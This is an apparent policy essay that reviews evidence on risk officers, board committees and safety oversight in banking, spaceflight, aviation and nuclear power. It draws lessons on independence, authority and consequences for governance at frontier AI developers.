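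Ellul and Yerramilli measured danger mainly by tail risk, the average fall in a company's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. It averaged 4.7% from 1995 to 2010. An increase of one standard deviation in the index, roughly the difference between a middling bank and one in the top sixth, was associated with 5.4% lower tail risk the following year, or 13.2% lower when they compared each bank with itself over time. So on a typical very bad day, the stronger bank's shares would fall by about 4.4% or 4.1% instead of 4.7%. In the crisis years, tail risk was 10.6% lower for banks whose earlier index was one standard deviation higher, and banks with a higher index also had fewer bad loans.

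These effects are modest, and the risk officers may not have caused them. A cautious bank might appoint a strong risk officer and also make safer loans, with the officer contributing little to the lower risk. Comparing each bank with itself over time accounts for lasting differences in caution, but not for a bank becoming more cautious and doing both at once. To address this, Ellul and Yerramilli used only the part of a bank's index that they could predict from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their controls between 1998 and 2000. The link with lower risk remained. They concluded that changes in banks' appetite for risk couldn't explain the whole result, but called the two explanations very difficult to separate.

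An earlier version of the paper, *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2010), reported that banks with a high index held fewer risky mortgage securities, the assets at the centre of the crisis. In the 2012 version, this link was no longer significant once the analysis allowed for the disproportionately large holdings of the biggest banks.

#### Reporting to the board or to the chief executive

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, compared 85 fairly large US banks according to whom the risk officer reported to. The banks' shares lost 26% on average between July 2007 and December 2008. After adjusting for other differences, they found that returns were about 24 percentage points higher at banks where the risk officer reported to the board, and about 28 points lower where the officer reported to the chief executive,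 than at the remaining banks.

The gap is huge, but only seven banks had a risk officer who reported to the board and only six had one who reported to the chief executive. With 16 explanatory variables and 85 banks, a few lucky or unlucky banks could account for much of the gap, so its size isn't persuasive. Its direction fits the argument that a chief executive may suppress a risk officer's objections.

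Other results give less support to formal structures. Having the risk officer on the executive board made no measurable difference. Having a risk committee was associated with returns about 31 points lower, before counting its meetings, and each yearly meeting with returns about 5 points higher. The estimates therefore favoured having a committee only if it met more than six times a year, and the average committee met four times.

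Banks with more independent directors did no better either, and in some of the analyses they did worse. Aebi and colleagues suggest that boards had pushed banks to take risks that shareholders wanted but that turned out badly. A director who is independent of the chief executive can still want to take the same risks.

*Risk governance*, another study of US bank holding companies, found that a board's practices for setting risk appetite (roughly, its risk tolerance) were strongly associated with both performance and tail risk. Again, the practices may not be the cause, because careful banks may be the first to adopt them.

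### What happened when the law required the roles

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. Because some banks already had both and others had to create them, the law created something closer to an experiment.

*Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) used data on 94 banks from 2005 to 2015. It first compared the change in risk at banks that the law had forced to add a risk committee or a risk officer with the change at banks that already complied. It then compared banks just above each of the law's size thresholds with banks just below it. Neither comparison showed that a committee or a risk officer reduced risk, and the first gave weak evidence that risk officers increased it.

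Risk did fall after the law passed, but not because of these roles as far as Balasubramanyan and colleagues could tell. Their comparisons near the thresholds say little about the very largest banks, and they measured whether a role existed, not how much power it had. A bank that appoints a risk officer only under legal compulsion is probably not very interested in what the officer thinks. (By 2008 every bank in Ellul and Yerramilli's sample had a chief risk officer, on their broad definition, so the title alone can't explain which banks coped best.)

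They also cite research by Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, who found that banks used more derivatives after hiring a risk officer. The researchers attribute this to "moral licensing", in which people who have done something responsible feel entitled to take a chance. If that is right, a risk role that exists in name only can be worse than having no such role. AI developers could create roles like this if they fill the roles listed in the EU's Code of Practice only to satisfy the regulator.

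### HBOS: three lines and a failed bank

HBOS, one of Britain's largest banks, had business divisions, a group risk function and internal audit, so it formally had all three lines of the three lines model. It nearly collapsed in 2008 and needed a taxpayer bailout of £20.5 billion, according to IBTimes UK. According to UK Parliament's *Failure of HBOS linked to "colossal failure of senior management"* (2013), the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, an inquiry by members of both houses, estimated that losses in three of the bank's divisions would have made it insolvent regardless of its funding.

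The Commission found that HBOS's risk function had low status compared with the divisions that earned the money. Successive heads of group risk had little experience of the work and expected their next promotion to come from elsewhere in the bank. *The failure of HBOS plc*, a report by the financial regulators (the FCA and PRA), also describes failings in how the bank ran the second and third lines.

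Paul Moore, HBOS's former head of regulatory risk, told members of Parliament in 2009 that the bank had dismissed him after he warned that its sales culture was out of control. HBOS denied this, and a review by KPMG, which was also the bank's auditor, had sided with HBOS.

In *Changing banking for good* (2013), the Commission also criticized the three lines model. Many banks had adopted the model with regulators' encouragement, and the Commission thought it had given them a false sense of security. In the Commission's view, the model had blurred responsibility, risk and audit staff lacked the standing to challenge the people making money, and much of the work had become box-ticking.

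Extra checks can make an organisation less safe if people rely on them too much. Suppose a team working alone catches 90% of its own dangerous mistakes. A reviewer who catches half of the rest would raise the total to 95%. But if the team becomes less careful because someone else will check its work, and catches only 70%, the two together catch 85%, which is less than the team caught alone.

Other banks had the same three lines of defence and survived, so HBOS doesn't show that this usually happens. The case is better evidence that the model can exist on paper without controlling risk than that it does harm.

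The Commission's main remedy was to make named senior managers responsible for specific areas, much as a risk owner is. In a House of Lords debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Banking* (2013), a speaker said this would remove the defence of "I didn't know" or "I wasn't there". However, naming managers is of little use if nobody acts against them. A reviewer who later reported on the regulator told the Treasury Committee that its enforcement staff had taken a "very negative approach" to cases against senior bankers.

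### Columbia and the 737 MAX: safety staff without power

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on February 1, 2003, killing seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had hit its left wing shortly after launch. Engineers who saw the impact on film made three requests for pictures of the wing in orbit, and managers didn't pursue them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported in August 2003, thought a rescue by another shuttle would have been difficult but feasible if NASA had found the damage early enough.

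NASA had safety staff at the relevant meetings, but the Board found that they were passive and gave dissenting engineers no way to be heard. They also depended on the shuttle programme for their funding and lacked the people and authority to do much analysis of their own. NASA normally asked for proof that the shuttle was safe, but managers in effect asked the engineers to prove that it was unsafe, which they could not do without the pictures.

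After the shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a presidential commission recommended an independent safety office. NASA created one at its headquarters but left the shuttle programme in control of much of the safety work. In 2003, the board that investigated the loss of the shuttle Columbia recommended that NASA create an independent technical authority with its own funding and give a headquarters office direct authority over shuttle safety.

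The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some employees of aircraft manufacturers check designs on its behalf. They know the aircraft better than most officials could, but the manufacturer pays and promotes them. This divided their loyalties, which was the problem at Boeing. Two of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after faulty data from a single sensor triggered MCAS, software that pushed the nose down.

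The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published its findings in September 2020. In 2015, one of the employees working on the FAA's behalf had asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Several knew that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation, and that the pilot considered the results catastrophic. The Committee found no sign that they had told the FAA. In a 2016 company survey that the Committee obtained, 39% of these employees said they faced undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

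Boeing's directors may not have been asking about aircraft safety. In 2021 a Delaware judge allowed shareholders to sue them under the Caremark standard, based on allegations that the board had no committee responsible for safety and no regular process for discussing it. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid. Boeing had created a safety committee in 2019, but in February 2024 an expert panel appointed by the FAA found that managers could retaliate against employees who act for the regulator.

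Aviation also has one of the best reporting systems in any industry. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports of near misses from pilots and others. NASA runs the system because pilots didn't trust the FAA, which can take away their licences. Pilots who promptly report an accidental violation can usually avoid a penalty.

### Why nuclear operators let their peers inspect them

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year American nuclear operators had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sets standards for running plants and inspects every member, typically about every two years. INPO staff and experienced managers from other plants watch people work for about two weeks, then grade the plant on a five-point scale.

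INPO keeps the grades secret from the public, but at an annual meeting, chief executives learn how one another's plants performed. The political scientist Joseph Rees, whose *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) is the standard account, thought that embarrassment in front of their peers strongly affected the executives.

His title gives the main reason operators accepted inspection. They believed that the public and the government would blame the whole industry for another serious accident, however well most plants were run. Under federal law, the owner of every reactor can also be charged for damage from an accident at any other. Most operators sold power in separate regions, so they could show another utility how to run a turbine without helping a competitor. The industry's insurer also considered INPO's grades when setting premiums.

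The Nuclear Regulatory Commission backed up INPO's peer pressure with its power to shut a plant down. INPO had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much result. In 1987 the Commission closed the plant after learning that operators slept on duty. INPO's president then wrote a scathing assessment for the owner's board, and the company's two most senior executives soon left. Peer pressure had not been enough until the regulator's order was in force.

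Emergency shutdowns at American nuclear plants became much rarer after INPO was created. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the regulator also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators were gaining experience. Both INPO and the regulator failed to catch damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold in the pressure.

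### What separates working governance from paperwork

A safety role is likely to be more than paperwork if the people in it are independent of the team they check, have the time and skill to form their own view, can reach the board, and know that ignoring them has consequences. Each of these conditions is weak without the others. By his own account, Moore was willing to object at HBOS, but the managers he criticised could remove him. Boeing's employees had expertise and delegated legal authority but still depended on Boeing for their careers. NASA's safety staff were present but had little analysis to contribute.

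Consequences for ignoring a warning are the easiest part to leave out, because nobody has to think about them until someone ignores one. They can be punishments, but they can also be a higher insurance bill or a rule that any launch over the risk officer's objection goes to the board. When NASA's managers didn't pursue the requests for pictures, the procedure didn't require them to explain why.

The case studies make this list look better supported than it is, because investigators began with a disaster and looked backwards for what had gone wrong. Plenty of organisations underfund their safety staff without having a disaster, and official reports don't cover them. The bank studies avoid this problem by including banks that did well. They broadly support giving risk officers power, but they don't show which ingredient matters. When Ellul and Yerramilli looked separately at the risk officer's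 relative pay and the board's oversight, and compared each bank with itself over time, neither had a significant link to tail risk. The parts may only work together, or 72 banks may be too few to separate their effects.

### How much of this applies to AI?

The ways governance failed in other industries probably apply well to AI developers. A safety team that relies on the product chief for its budget is in much the same position whether the product is a shuttle or a language model. It is much less certain that an AI developer would get the benefits that some banks and nuclear plants seem to have had.

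Even a benefit as large as the one in banking would leave most of the risk. If a developer had a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe and better governance cut it by 13%, the chance would still be 0.87%. The bank studies measured losses to the banks' own shareholders, whereas most of the harm from AI could fall on people with no stake in the developer.

#### Few accidents and few companies

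Researchers could study banks because there were dozens of them and their shares traded every day. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers, and AI has not yet caused a catastrophe. Suppose three developers had strong governance and three had weak governance, and strong governance halved the rate of severe accidents from one every ten years per company to one every twenty. Over a decade, the weak group would have 3 accidents on average and the strong group 1.5. If accidents happened independently, there would still be about a 32% chance that the strong group had at least as many as the weak one. Even a decade of accident data might therefore not show that governance had worked, and decisions about how to govern AI companies can't wait that long.

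Near misses are more common, and the incidents of 2026 included several, but organisations don't reliably learn from them. Banks that had large losses in the 1998 Russian crisis had weaker risk controls than other banks over the following decade, and Ellul and Yerramilli found no sign that these banks had strengthened their controls more than the others had.

#### Rapid change and weak measurement

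INPO's inspectors could visit a reactor every two years because it changed little between visits. An AI developer might release several new models in that time. The 737 MAX was an update of a 1960s aircraft, and its fatal flaw was in the new part. An inspector who spends most of the time on what hasn't changed will miss the same kind of problem in AI.

A risk officer at a bank can point to the size of a loan, and a nuclear inspector can count emergency shutdowns, but a risk officer at an AI developer may have only a disputed test score. The burden of proof therefore matters more than it does in banking. If staff must prove that a model is dangerous before anyone will delay it, weak measurement favours the launch, as the missing photographs did at NASA. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious alerts avoids this problem, but only for training and testing.

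#### Harm that nobody can undo

In other industries, the strongest reforms came after a disaster. Regulators grounded the 737 MAX for about 20 months, NASA stopped shuttle flights for two and a half years, and the British government kept HBOS's customers from losing their deposits. Despite the deaths, each disaster was limited enough for the industry to recover and change its rules. An AI developer might not get the chance to recover if copies of a dangerous model spread or a system escaped human control. Fines, dismissals and lawsuits would then come too late, so the consequences for ignoring advice have to take effect before a launch.

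#### No experienced regulator behind the checks

INPO could be polite to its members partly because a regulator could close their plants. AI evaluators such as METR don't yet have a comparable regulator to rely on. The EU's powers to fine developers are new, and Britain's regulator is only a proposal. Having a regulator isn't sufficient, since the FAA had decades of experience and strong legal powers but still relied too much on Boeing's employees.

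AI developers share some of the nuclear operators' motives, since a disaster at one developer would probably bring stricter laws for all. But they compete for the same customers, and knowing how a rival trains its models could be worth billions. They would therefore be much less willing than nuclear operators to let in inspectors from other companies in their industry. Independent evaluators avoid this problem, but a chief executive may care less about their opinion than about a rival's.
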